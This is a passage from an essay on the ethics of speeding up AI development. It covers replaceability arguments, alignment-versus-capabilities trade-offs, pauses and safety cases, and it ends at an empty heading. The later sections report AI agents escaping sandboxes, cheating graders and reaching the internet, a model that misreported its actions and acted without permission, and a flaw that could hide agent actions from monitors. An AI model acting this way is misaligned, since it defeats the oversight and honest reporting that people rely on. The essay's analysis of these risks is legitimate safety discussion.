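The duty also seems to grow with a person's influence. Epoch only studies AI, so Sevilla's private hopes may have little effect on when it arrives. The founders of Mechanize, however, set out to make it arrive as soon as possible. If they were thinking of their parents when they chose that pace, their motive would be understandable, but they could not use it to justify the pace to a stranger's child.

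## Whether the work would happen anyway

The founders might tell that child that the technology was coming whatever they did. People who give this answer often treat two claims as one. The first is that full automation will arrive sooner or later, no matter what anyone decides. The second is that if a particular person or company stayed out, somebody else would do the same work and nothing would change. Either can be true without the other. A voter in a large country can be nearly certain that his vote won't decide the election even when nobody knows who will win. And a bridge that a city is bound to build one day may still open five years earlier because one engineer pushed for it.

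### The case for inevitability

In their October 2025 essay, Barnett and his co-founders compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor in the end whatever barriers people put in its way. The founders think humanity has very little choice about what it develops or in what order, because each technology needs earlier ones, as the telescope needed ground lenses.

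The founders first point to inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day. The founders see the same pattern in AI. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and they infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model became available around 2020.

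This is good evidence that an invention follows quickly once it is possible and many people want it. It is weaker evidence about when an invention becomes possible, because that depends on who paid for the earlier steps. Nvidia's revenue came from people who decided to buy its chips. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, lists some other decisions behind the present boom. Google published its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. That depends on whether another laboratory would have made similar choices a little later, which neither he nor the founders can settle.

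Their other main evidence comes from civilisations that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been separated from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet they had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army, much as Spain did. The founders conclude that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem.

Drago answers that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built a road more than sixty miles long but had no carts to use on it. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago notes that people can push wheelbarrows. He also mentions a second-century BC Greek machine for astronomical calculations that nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD.

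The founders could accept all of this, because carts and calculating machines did arrive everywhere in the end. Drago complains that this makes their claim impossible to refute, since they can always say that a missing technology needs more time. He is right about the strongest form of the claim. A looser version, that useful technologies tend to spread over the centuries, is probably true. But we can't infer much from it about the next twenty years, the period that matters for almost everyone now alive.

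The founders try to explain why some technologies do seem to have been stopped. They argue that countries could do without nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants did the same job for a similar price. Nothing else can do what nuclear weapons do, so many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The founders expect prevention to fail whenever a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They add that Catholic monarchs failed to control printing, that smugglers carried British machine designs abroad, and that American limits on encryption software collapsed within five years in the 1990s.

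The nuclear example is less one-sided than they suggest. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though more could build them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. AI will be harder to restrain in one respect, because companies can sell it to everybody, while a warhead earns its owner nothing. It may be easier to restrain in another, because training a leading model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips that very few companies can make, whereas encryption software fits on a disk. A government that wanted to slow AI development could find the data centres and chipmakers involved, though that would help less once somebody leaked a finished model.

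The founders admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a serious advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. This explanation is reasonable, since a cloned genius needs twenty years to grow up and a good coding agent can pay for itself in weeks. But people have held back for a generation. One critic of the essay said that a delay of that length might be very useful for AI, because by the end researchers would know much more about how to build it safely.

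The last step in the founders' argument is that AI will replace workers, not just assist them. They compare a better vacuum cleaner, which still needs someone to push it, with a factory that makes a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Once the robots are good enough, they argue, firms that use them will outcompete firms that don't.

Drago proposes first building AI that assists people and making it good enough to compete. He compares this to solar power, which was very expensive until governments subsidised it and manufacturers learned to make it cheaply. He expects people whose jobs are at risk to pay well for tools that keep them employable, and more customers would mean faster improvement. They can only pay while they have an income, so he thinks the work has to start now. Drago has an interest in this, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI for individual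 users. Part of his case also rested on how clumsy AI agents were in 2025, and that part is weaker now that agents have improved. He may be right that better tools would keep people in work for longer, but it is harder to see why an employer would keep paying for a person with a tool once a machine alone did the job better and for less.

### Why inevitability is no reason to hurry

The founders argue that full automation will come eventually, but they concede that people may be able to delay it or regulate its use, and they describe the remaining choice as whether to hasten it or wait for others. Even if they are right, inevitability can't be their reason for hastening it, because when and how automation arrives still matters to the people it affects.

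If AI is coming anyway, waiting would if anything do less harm, because a pause would delay cures rather than prevent them forever. The only harm would be the lives lost during the pause, and whether the added safety is worth those lives is the break-even question again. The founders' case for speed therefore rests on their claim that automation is desirable.

Another reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees with the founders that technology largely shapes societies. It argues that this is a reason to worry, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less reason to treat them well. In response to the founders' image of the stream, it points out that plenty of the world's water is not in the sea, and that some has been frozen in glaciers for a million years. Similarly, the Amish have kept out of much of modern life despite strong incentives to join it.

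The same author makes a better argument using the end of the British Empire. Britain was probably always going to lose its colonies, but how it lost them mattered to the people who lived there. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

Full automation could vary in the same way. Drago quotes an article from early 2025 in which Barnett gave roughly a one-in-three chance that human wages would crash below subsistence within twenty years. If that happens, laws on welfare and ownership will matter a great deal, and a slower transition would give governments longer to prepare them. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts that slowness also does harm, and expects some campaigns against self-driving cars to lead to many deaths. But it objects to builders who present themselves as "innocent agents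 of gravity" when they have chosen to go faster.

Jan Kulveit, who studies how AI could gradually take power away from people, made the more basic objection that the founders treat humanity's weakness at making joint decisions as permanent, when institutions and technology could improve it. One reader answered that such improvement might take a hundred years or more, while AI will be a problem within a few decades. This is a strong reply to anyone counting on a wiser civilisation to arrive in time, but a weaker one to proposals for a modest delay, which a few governments might be enough to bring about.

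Believing that a technology is inevitable may also help make it so, if officials who think nobody can stop it don't try. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare texts by people who fear AI will kill everyone, enthusiasts who want it faster, and critics of its present harms. They conclude that all three camps tend to treat AI's course as fixed, and that this narrows the policies people consider. However, they study only one text from each camp and don't measure any effect on legislation.

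### George, Glover and the job that someone else will take

The claim about individuals has a longer history in philosophy. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist in poor health who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the job won't disappear if George refuses it, and that the next candidate has no such scruples and would work much harder at it.

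Williams thought a utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. He thought this left out something important about George, whose opposition to such weapons is part of who he is. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of teaching notes, connects this objection to another of his, that utilitarians hold people responsible for too much of what others do. If George refuses and the keen candidate builds worse weapons, a utilitarian counts those weapons against George.

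An optimistic developer can't easily rely on this case. George would do the job reluctantly and slowly, so his taking it might help. The founders of Mechanize wanted to speed AI up, so they have more in common with the keen candidate. That candidate couldn't say that the work would go just as fast without him, because the colleague worries that he would speed it up.

Jonathan Glover wrote the best-known paper on this kind of excuse in 1975. Its Polish version, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), also begins with a scientist who takes a job in weapons research because somebody else would do it otherwise. Glover notes that this would excuse almost any terrible job, since someone can always be found to work even as a hired killer. Yet he thinks the excuse is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their results. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021)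 sums up his position as accepting that an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong. Glover's main point is that people claim far too easily that their acts make no difference.

People often mistake a tiny effect for no effect. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from anyone for the victim to notice. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for his share of the total, however many people it is spread across.

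He treats elections differently. A candidate who wins by one vote has won completely, so a vote that doesn't change the winner has no direct effect on the result. AI development resembles both cases. Progress adds up like the beans, since each improvement brings advanced AI slightly closer. A catastrophe might be more like an election, if it depended on whether safety researchers finished some piece of work in time. But nobody knows where the cutoff is, so a developer who speeds things up slightly takes a small risk of being the one who leaves them too little time.

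Glover also asks what else changes when someone takes the job. The scientist could have done something more useful, and colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research once he joins it. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when a party loses votes because people see that it is losing them. The launch of Mechanize may have had this kind of effect, since its founders came from a group that many people associated with caution. Glover admits that such effects won't always decide the question. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might have good enough reason to accept, but few AI engineers are in that position.

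William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, applied similar reasoning to careers in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that people can often do more good by taking a well-paid job, even a morally controversial one, and giving away much of the money than by working for a charity. His reason was that if they turned the job down, someone else would do it and probably give away less. Three years later he and Benjamin Todd advised readers of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that it is nearly always a mistake to take a job that does serious harm for the sake of a greater good. The two positions are compatible, but someone who suspects that his work is dangerous would find much less reassurance in the later one.

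### What a small company changes

To use invented numbers, suppose a company supplies 0.1% of a year's AI progress, and that if it didn't exist, others would make up 80% of its contribution. The remaining 20% brings advanced AI forward by 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 years, or about an hour and three quarters.

If advanced AI goes well and prevents all of the 62 million deaths a year, bringing it 0.0002 years (about 1 hour 45 minutes) sooner saves about 12,400 people. Suppose, though, that each year of haste adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The company then adds 0.0002 percentage points, or two chances in a million. Multiplied by the 8.2 billion people now alive, that is about 16,400 expected deaths.

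| Share of the work that others would replace | Time gained | Lives saved, at most | Expected deaths | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 hours | 62,000 | 82,000 | −20,000 |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 12,400 | 16,400 | −4,000 |
| 95% | 26 minutes | 3,100 | 4,100 | −1,000 |
| All | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If others would do some of the work anyway, the benefit and the harm of doing it shrink by the same proportion. This can make a harmful job less harmful, or harmless if others would replace all of the work, but it can't make the job good. For the balance to become positive, the risk has to be lower or the benefits higher. For example, someone who thinks each year of haste adds only half a point of risk would get 8,200 expected deaths in the second row instead of 16,400, and a net gain of 4,200 lives.

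If a developer's work would happen anyway, so would most of the good it does. He therefore can't count the lives his speed saves and then dismiss the danger because somebody else would have caused it. Barnett's defence of acceleration depends on his company having made a difference.

If the figures are right, there is a one in 500,000 chance that the company's haste kills everybody. Otherwise it kills nobody, and it saves thousands if AI goes well. The developer would therefore almost certainly never see his work do any harm, even if its expected harm outweighed its expected benefit.

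Only something that a replacement wouldn't do can outweigh the harm. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, the company in the second row could make up for its 4,000 expected deaths by donating $20 million that its replacements would have kept. If no one would have replaced it, it would have to donate $100 million. Replaceability therefore helps MacAskill's donor by reducing the donation needed to outweigh the harm.

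### When one contribution counts for more

The 80% in the example was a guess, and economists have a way of thinking about it. When a worker refuses a job, the employer has to offer slightly higher pay to fill the gap. This attracts other workers, but it also leads employers to hire slightly fewer people. Let s be the percentage by which the supply of workers rises when pay rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which employers cut hiring. If the workers are equally good, others replace this share of the lost work:

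s / (s + d).

With s at 2 and d at 0.5, the share is 80%. If the skill is rare and s is only 0.25, the share falls to a third.

The best AI researchers seem to be among the few people who are hard to replace. Drago reports that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars, and reportedly had to add another 500 million before he accepted. No company would pay that for someone it could easily replace. The talks between Google and Mechanize suggest that a small team can also be hard to replace, though the price may also have reflected Google's hurry or a wish to keep the team from its rivals. A typical programmer at a large laboratory is much easier to replace.

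A new method can matter far more than a year of ordinary work. If a startup finds a way to build training tasks that is worth 5% of a year's progress, and nobody else finds it before advanced AI arrives, then AI comes about 18 days sooner. That is 250 times the effect in the example, and it applies to both the benefits and the harms. If a competitor would have found the method six months later, much of the lead may disappear before advanced AI arrives. The founders' stories of simultaneous invention therefore suggest that most inventors, including those who hope to save lives, change less than they think.

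If laboratories have plenty of chips and researchers but too few good training tasks, a supplier of tasks speeds up the rest of their work, whereas extra tasks add little if chips are the scarce input. If the founders of Mechanize were right that models lacked realistic training environments, they were working on a bottleneck, and their effect was larger than their headcount suggests. Other firms, including the data suppliers Surge and Mercor, also sold training environments, so part of the gap would have closed without Mechanize, though nobody outside the laboratories has published the figures that would show how much.

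### How people behave when they may not be decisive

Even a sound argument can do damage if everybody acts on it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this using the choice described earlier between money and a mouse's life. Of 124 students who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took €10 and let it die. Another 128 students decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. Each could take €10 or refuse it, and if even one took the money, all eight of the group's mice died.

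In the groups, 58.6% of students took the money, although a decisive student now killed eight mice instead of one. All the mice died. Students who thought they were unlikely to be decisive were much more likely to take the money.

Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a student would need at least €30 to kill the mice if the decision were entirely his, so he would refuse €10. If he thinks his refusal has only a one-in-four chance of saving them, refusing is worth only €7.50 to him on average, so he takes the €10. His decision makes it less likely that the next student's refusal would save the mice, so students who care more about them may give in as well. From the students' choices and beliefs, the researchers estimated that the students valued the eight mice at about €71 on average. That estimate depends on strong assumptions about how people's values vary, but it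 is consistent with most students disliking the result they ended up with.

The group got similar results when it replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the students deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of giving €15 to the charity. In groups of eight, where a single selfish choice cancelled the whole donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. When the researchers had the students choose again without warning, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but barely changed among those deciding alone. Another 240 students chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Of these, 72.1% kept the money, and only two of the thirty groups made their donation.

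The students generally overestimated their own influence. At the refusal rates in the mouse experiment, the chance that all seven other members of a group refused was about 0.2%, so almost nobody who took the money changed the outcome. Among students in that experiment who were certain their choice wouldn't change the outcome, about 18% still turned down the €10.

An engineer working on AI capabilities has a weaker excuse than these students had. Once one student had taken the money, the next could do no further harm, because the mice would die anyway. But until advanced AI arrives, each additional engineer brings it slightly closer, just as each bandit took another bean.

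Falk and colleagues also quote Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses as its finance chief. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it." A strict consequentialist might excuse him if the replacement would have done exactly the same. But Fastow was unusually good at hiding losses, and another finance chief might have been worse at it.

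## Whether capabilities should wait for alignment

If each extra engineer brings advanced AI slightly closer, an engineer could choose to wait until somebody knows how to align it. Critics of capabilities work disagree about how long to wait. Some want the work to stop until researchers have solved alignment. Others would let it continue as long as alignment advances faster. The most permissive would allow each new ability once developers have the safeguards it requires. An optimistic developer may be able to answer one of these demands well but not another.

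### Stopping until alignment is solved

The Statement on Superintelligence is the best-known public version of the strictest demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published it in October 2025. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

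By this standard, AI is aligned enough when most scientists are convinced that it is and the public agrees. Requiring public agreement would answer the complaint that nobody asked the people at risk. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists have reached a consensus, and they are far from one. In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. An optimist could reasonably worry that a stubborn minority would keep the ban in place forever.

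The statement covers only superintelligence, so it would not ban all capabilities work. A company that sells programming exercises could truthfully say that it isn't building superintelligence, but some of the labs that buy such exercises say they are trying to build it.

Jan Kulveit made a similar demand when Mechanize launched, in a reaction that thezvi collected. He thought that rushing towards full automation with no sensible answer to "gradual disempowerment" was as unwise as rushing towards superintelligence with no plan for alignment. Gradual disempowerment means that people would lose power as employers and governments stopped needing their work. Better alignment wouldn't prevent it, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still replace all of the owner's workers. A sufficient answer would have to be something like widely shared ownership of AI companies, or welfare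 rights that a later government couldn't easily repeal. Voters and legislators would have to judge whether an answer was sufficient, since engineers have no special knowledge of this.

The founders could object that no society has met such a demand. Countries built their welfare states during and after industrialisation. But workers could strike for those reforms because the factories needed their labour.

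Some people who want a ban might welcome fast automation. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that sudden job losses could unite workers in many countries behind a lasting ban on research into the most advanced AI. If automation came slowly, governments could calm the discontent with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that it may make sense, for a time, to support policies that speed up automation. They admit that this is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power. The plan might also fail if the public found out about it. Mechanize can hardly use this argument as a defence, since it justifies the company's work only if the public then stops it.

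### Letting alignment get ahead

Differential development means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Bostrom wrote about the idea in 2002. In AI, it requires alignment to advance faster than capabilities. Nobody has to stop work, but people should choose projects that shift the balance toward alignment.

A project can speed up alignment more than capabilities and still leave alignment unfinished when advanced AI arrives. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace and advanced AI is eight years away, so AI would arrive two years too early. A project that speeds up alignment by 20% and capabilities by 10% would shorten these times to 8.3 and 7.3 years, and AI would still arrive a year too early. If the project sped up alignment by 50% instead, researchers would finish about seven months before advanced AI arrived. Since nobody knows how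 much work alignment needs, nobody can guarantee that it will be ready in time.

Researchers can at least check whether a project improves safety more than general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, advise them to measure a new method's effect on both. For example, a method improves safety relative to general ability if it makes an image model better at detecting unfamiliar images but no better at labelling ordinary ones. They call an unintended gain in general ability a "capabilities externality", and warn that training language models on what users like could easily produce one, because users like smarter models.

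In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Several of the researchers who developed RLHF for language models were working on alignment, and saw it as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in 2022.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, told this history in *What just happened?*, a post from August 2026. He argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He gives examples from three companies:

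- **OpenAI:** Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the push to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed them. Some researchers joined a project that let a model browse the web because they hoped that looking things up would make it more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT reused much of that project's code.
- **DeepMind:** Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and persuaded his new colleagues to take language models seriously. He helped to start the company's first large one and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF, which the team presented as alignment research.
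- **Anthropic:** In their first paper, the company's researchers described building a general language assistant so that they could train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that they weren't making an existing assistant safer, because they had to invent one first.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, disputes part of this. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times larger trained without it. Their preferences may exaggerate the difference, since OpenAI had trained the small model to please raters like them. Even so, it is hard to believe that RLHF contributed little to ChatGPT, whose appeal was its helpful answers.

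It is less clear that the world would be safer if these researchers had stayed away. Other people might have found the same methods a little later and cared less about safety. Ngo doesn't claim to know whether speeding up AI has done net harm, but he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power. He thinks the researchers went wrong because arguments about the indirect effects of research are so flexible that people can use them to justify whatever they already want to do.

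That makes it risky to let researchers certify how their own work affects the balance between capabilities and alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika's measurements would help, but they would miss some of the largest effects. Ngo thinks ChatGPT's launch sped up AI so much because it brought billions of dollars into the field. No test of a training method would have predicted that investment.

Researchers also get little credit for holding back. A commenter on Ngo's post said that his group had noticed in early 2023 that language models were limited because they had no scratch space for reasoning. The group kept quiet because publishing the idea would have advanced capabilities. It later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He thought it might have grown and become better known if it had pursued such ideas.

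Whether a project is labeled safety or capabilities work is a poor guide to its effect, though some cases are easy. Training a larger model to sell it is capabilities work, and checking whether an existing model lies is mostly safety work. Methods that make a model better at doing what people ask are harder to classify, because alignment researchers want that improvement and customers pay for it.

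### Whether Mechanize's work is specialised

A capabilities company can also claim that it speeds up the safer kind of AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, defended Mechanize on these grounds when it launched. He thought general superintelligence was likely to be very dangerous, so he wanted companies to work on specialised AI that automates particular tasks, and he saw Mechanize as a step in that direction.

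Ngo replied that he had rarely heard a company pitch a more general product. He wrote that the word "narrow" is useless if it covers finishing long, open-ended tasks and coordinating with others. He expected autonomy to be the last piece of general intelligence that AI acquired, so he thought a company working on it would be removing one of the main obstacles to superintelligence. He added that tests of a skill help labs improve it by showing them where to direct their effort.

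In the same exchange, which thezvi reproduced, Kulveit argued that skills such as coordination make raw intelligence more useful, so an AI company that can buy training in them has more reason to race for a smarter model. Mowshowitz called the work "dual use", because data that teaches AI to do a job can also make it more generally intelligent.

Mechanize's launch announcement supports Ngo's side of this argument. The company's later focus on programming fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's description more closely, but it supports his case less than a focus on tax returns would have. People build AI by writing software, so an AI that only writes software can help to build a more general one.

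### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

An optimistic developer can reply that alignment can't come first, because researchers need capable models to study. They couldn't have learned how an AI agent deceives its supervisor by studying a model that could barely finish a paragraph. According to *What just happened?*, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving recalled that when the early models didn't follow instructions, the team decided to make them stronger.

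Hendrycks and Mazeika answered in 2022 that there were already plenty of important safety problems and very few people working on them. If a problem did need a stronger model, safety researchers could wait for the rest of the field to build it. This is a good answer to a safety researcher tempted to build one, but it depends on others continuing to advance capabilities, so it can't support a demand that everybody stop.

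The developer's reply was also much stronger in 2019 than it is now. Today's agents break out of isolated test environments and cheat graders, so researchers have plenty of bad behaviour to study. Future models may fail in new ways that researchers would learn about only by building them. But that would be true of every generation, including one that nobody could control, so it can't be a reason to keep building regardless.

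AI may also do some of the alignment research. Ngo writes that Anthropic has pushed hard towards this over the past year. If it works, each gain in capability could also speed up alignment, and a developer could say they were helping both.

Ngo objects that a model good at alignment research will be nearly as good at capabilities research. He thinks that if automated alignment research had existed a few years earlier, it might well have led to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. He has a similar worry about methods for judging work that no automatic grader can score, which alignment researchers want for supervising AI and AI companies want for training it. He expects these methods to become good enough to provide training data for current models, but not to supervise much more capable ones.

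It also seems easier to tell when capabilities research has worked than when alignment research has. If an AI proposes a better training method, the lab can try it and see whether the model's scores rise. But if the AI proposes a way to keep a much smarter model honest, tests may not reveal a flaw in the method until that model exists. Capabilities may therefore improve faster than alignment at a lab that automates both kinds of research, even if it puts equal effort into each.

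Automated research gives a lab good reason to build a capable model and then pause for a while so that the model can work on safety. Bostrom recommended pausing at the same point. Automated research gives a lab much less reason to keep working on capabilities and safety at the same time, and a lab under pressure from rivals will be tempted to use its best researchers, human or AI, on the next model.

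### Whether a pause would lower the risk

Barnett replies to all these demands that waiting would let many people die and achieve little. In the calculation described earlier, he supposed that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. Even if people used the time well enough to remove the whole risk, the pause would save 2% of the people now alive on average, while about 8% would die of ordinary causes in those ten years. His case against a long pause therefore rests mostly on his low estimate of the danger, and someone who puts the risk at 20% would need another reason to think that a pause would fail.

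The best-developed reason against waiting comes from people who are worried about AI. If developers hold back while chips and money pile up, somebody may later use them all at once, and AI might then improve too quickly for anyone to adapt. Worried researchers call this build-up an overhang. Christiano argued that investing more in language models now would slow progress later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. He thought it would be much better if training transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. If developers already spend $10 billion, nobody can suddenly spend ten times more than everyone else.

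Ngo finds the argument that speeding up AI now will slow it later too convenient. Progress usually makes further progress easier. Speeding up one ingredient of AI slows later progress only if some other ingredient is holding AI back by then. But people worried about AI have used the argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would be the limit. Chips seemed the most plausible limit. Ngo recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing that faster progress would help to prevent an overhang of unused chips. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would have made the overhang larger.

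The argument about overhangs is more useful as advice on how to design a pause. If training stops but factories keep making chips, the first training run after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it. Sterri and Skjelbred describe a similar danger in a ban on using AI that lets research continue. Pressure to lift the ban would grow as the systems improved, and once the ban ended, companies would release powerful AI that nobody had tested gradually in the real world. A pause on both research and chip production would avoid most of this, but it would be harder to agree on and would affect far more people.

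Sterri and Skjelbred hope that alignment research could continue under a ban, so that the world would be better prepared when the ban ended. Enforcers would then have to tell alignment research from capabilities research, which even the researchers in Ngo's history found difficult. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that a labour movement might ban alignment research too, for fear that it would lead to systems that replace workers.

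### The climber and the chalk

A stranger objection is that safety work itself may be dangerous. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. She will still fall if she gets it, but the chalk will let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her. If you are sure of all this, you shouldn't give her the chalk.

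The three philosophers then apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. AI will eventually suffer a serious safety failure, such as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

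It follows that we shouldn't add the safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle and invites readers to find the false premise. It adds that the argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions, since locking your door, for example, doesn't make burglars more powerful.

The most obvious objection to the argument is that failure isn't certain, but the argument still holds if safety work makes failure only slightly less likely. Suppose AI without safety work would soon fail and kill 10,000 people, while AI with safety work might never fail but would kill a million if it did. Safety work then reduces the expected number of deaths only if it brings the chance of failure below 1%. More generally, it has to reduce the chance of failure by a larger factor than it increases the damage a failure would do.

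Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI can be made nearly perfectly safe, because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. They compare the task to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas causing damage requires no aim. AI could help protect against harm, but even a brief period in which it could do more harm than it could prevent might be enough for disaster.

Their argument is weaker for measures that also limit the damage. They concede that it might be a good idea to fit the rock with handles, which make the climb easier but also give the climber something to grab as she falls. Many AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff when agents appear to cross an important security boundary. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the agents' work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the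 alert is a false alarm, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Such a system can stop an attack that has already begun.

This argument does not help an optimistic developer's case. If a fall is certain, the climber should come down, and the paper mentions a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence. Selling training tasks to AI companies would help the climber go higher, just as the chalk does. The argument is more troubling for people who hope to wait only until safety improves, because a developer may treat each improvement as permission to build something more dangerous.

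### Waiting for particular safeguards

AI companies have mostly accepted the mildest demand, that each new ability should wait for suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it could not assume alignment would keep pace with capabilities, and that it would slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough.

Developers in other dangerous industries have long written safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The developer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and to whom. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) extended the idea from finished products to training.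 The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

By then OpenAI had already paused twice. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It was also holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

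In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, so OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It told teams of its agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

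These pauses are modest evidence that waiting can achieve something. In less than two weeks, OpenAI found and closed real escape routes. But it was repairing its containment, which is much easier than making a model that won't try to escape. We can't infer from a few such pauses what ten years of alignment research would achieve.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was insufficiently aligned. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. thezvi welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model, so it delayed a product without giving up the underlying capability.

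OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic largely certify the safety of their own models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar arrangements at the other two companies. Google DeepMind planned to use its own safety councils, and Anthropic would refer the riskiest cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up to look after the public interest.

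METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack, also tested OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

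### When only one developer waits

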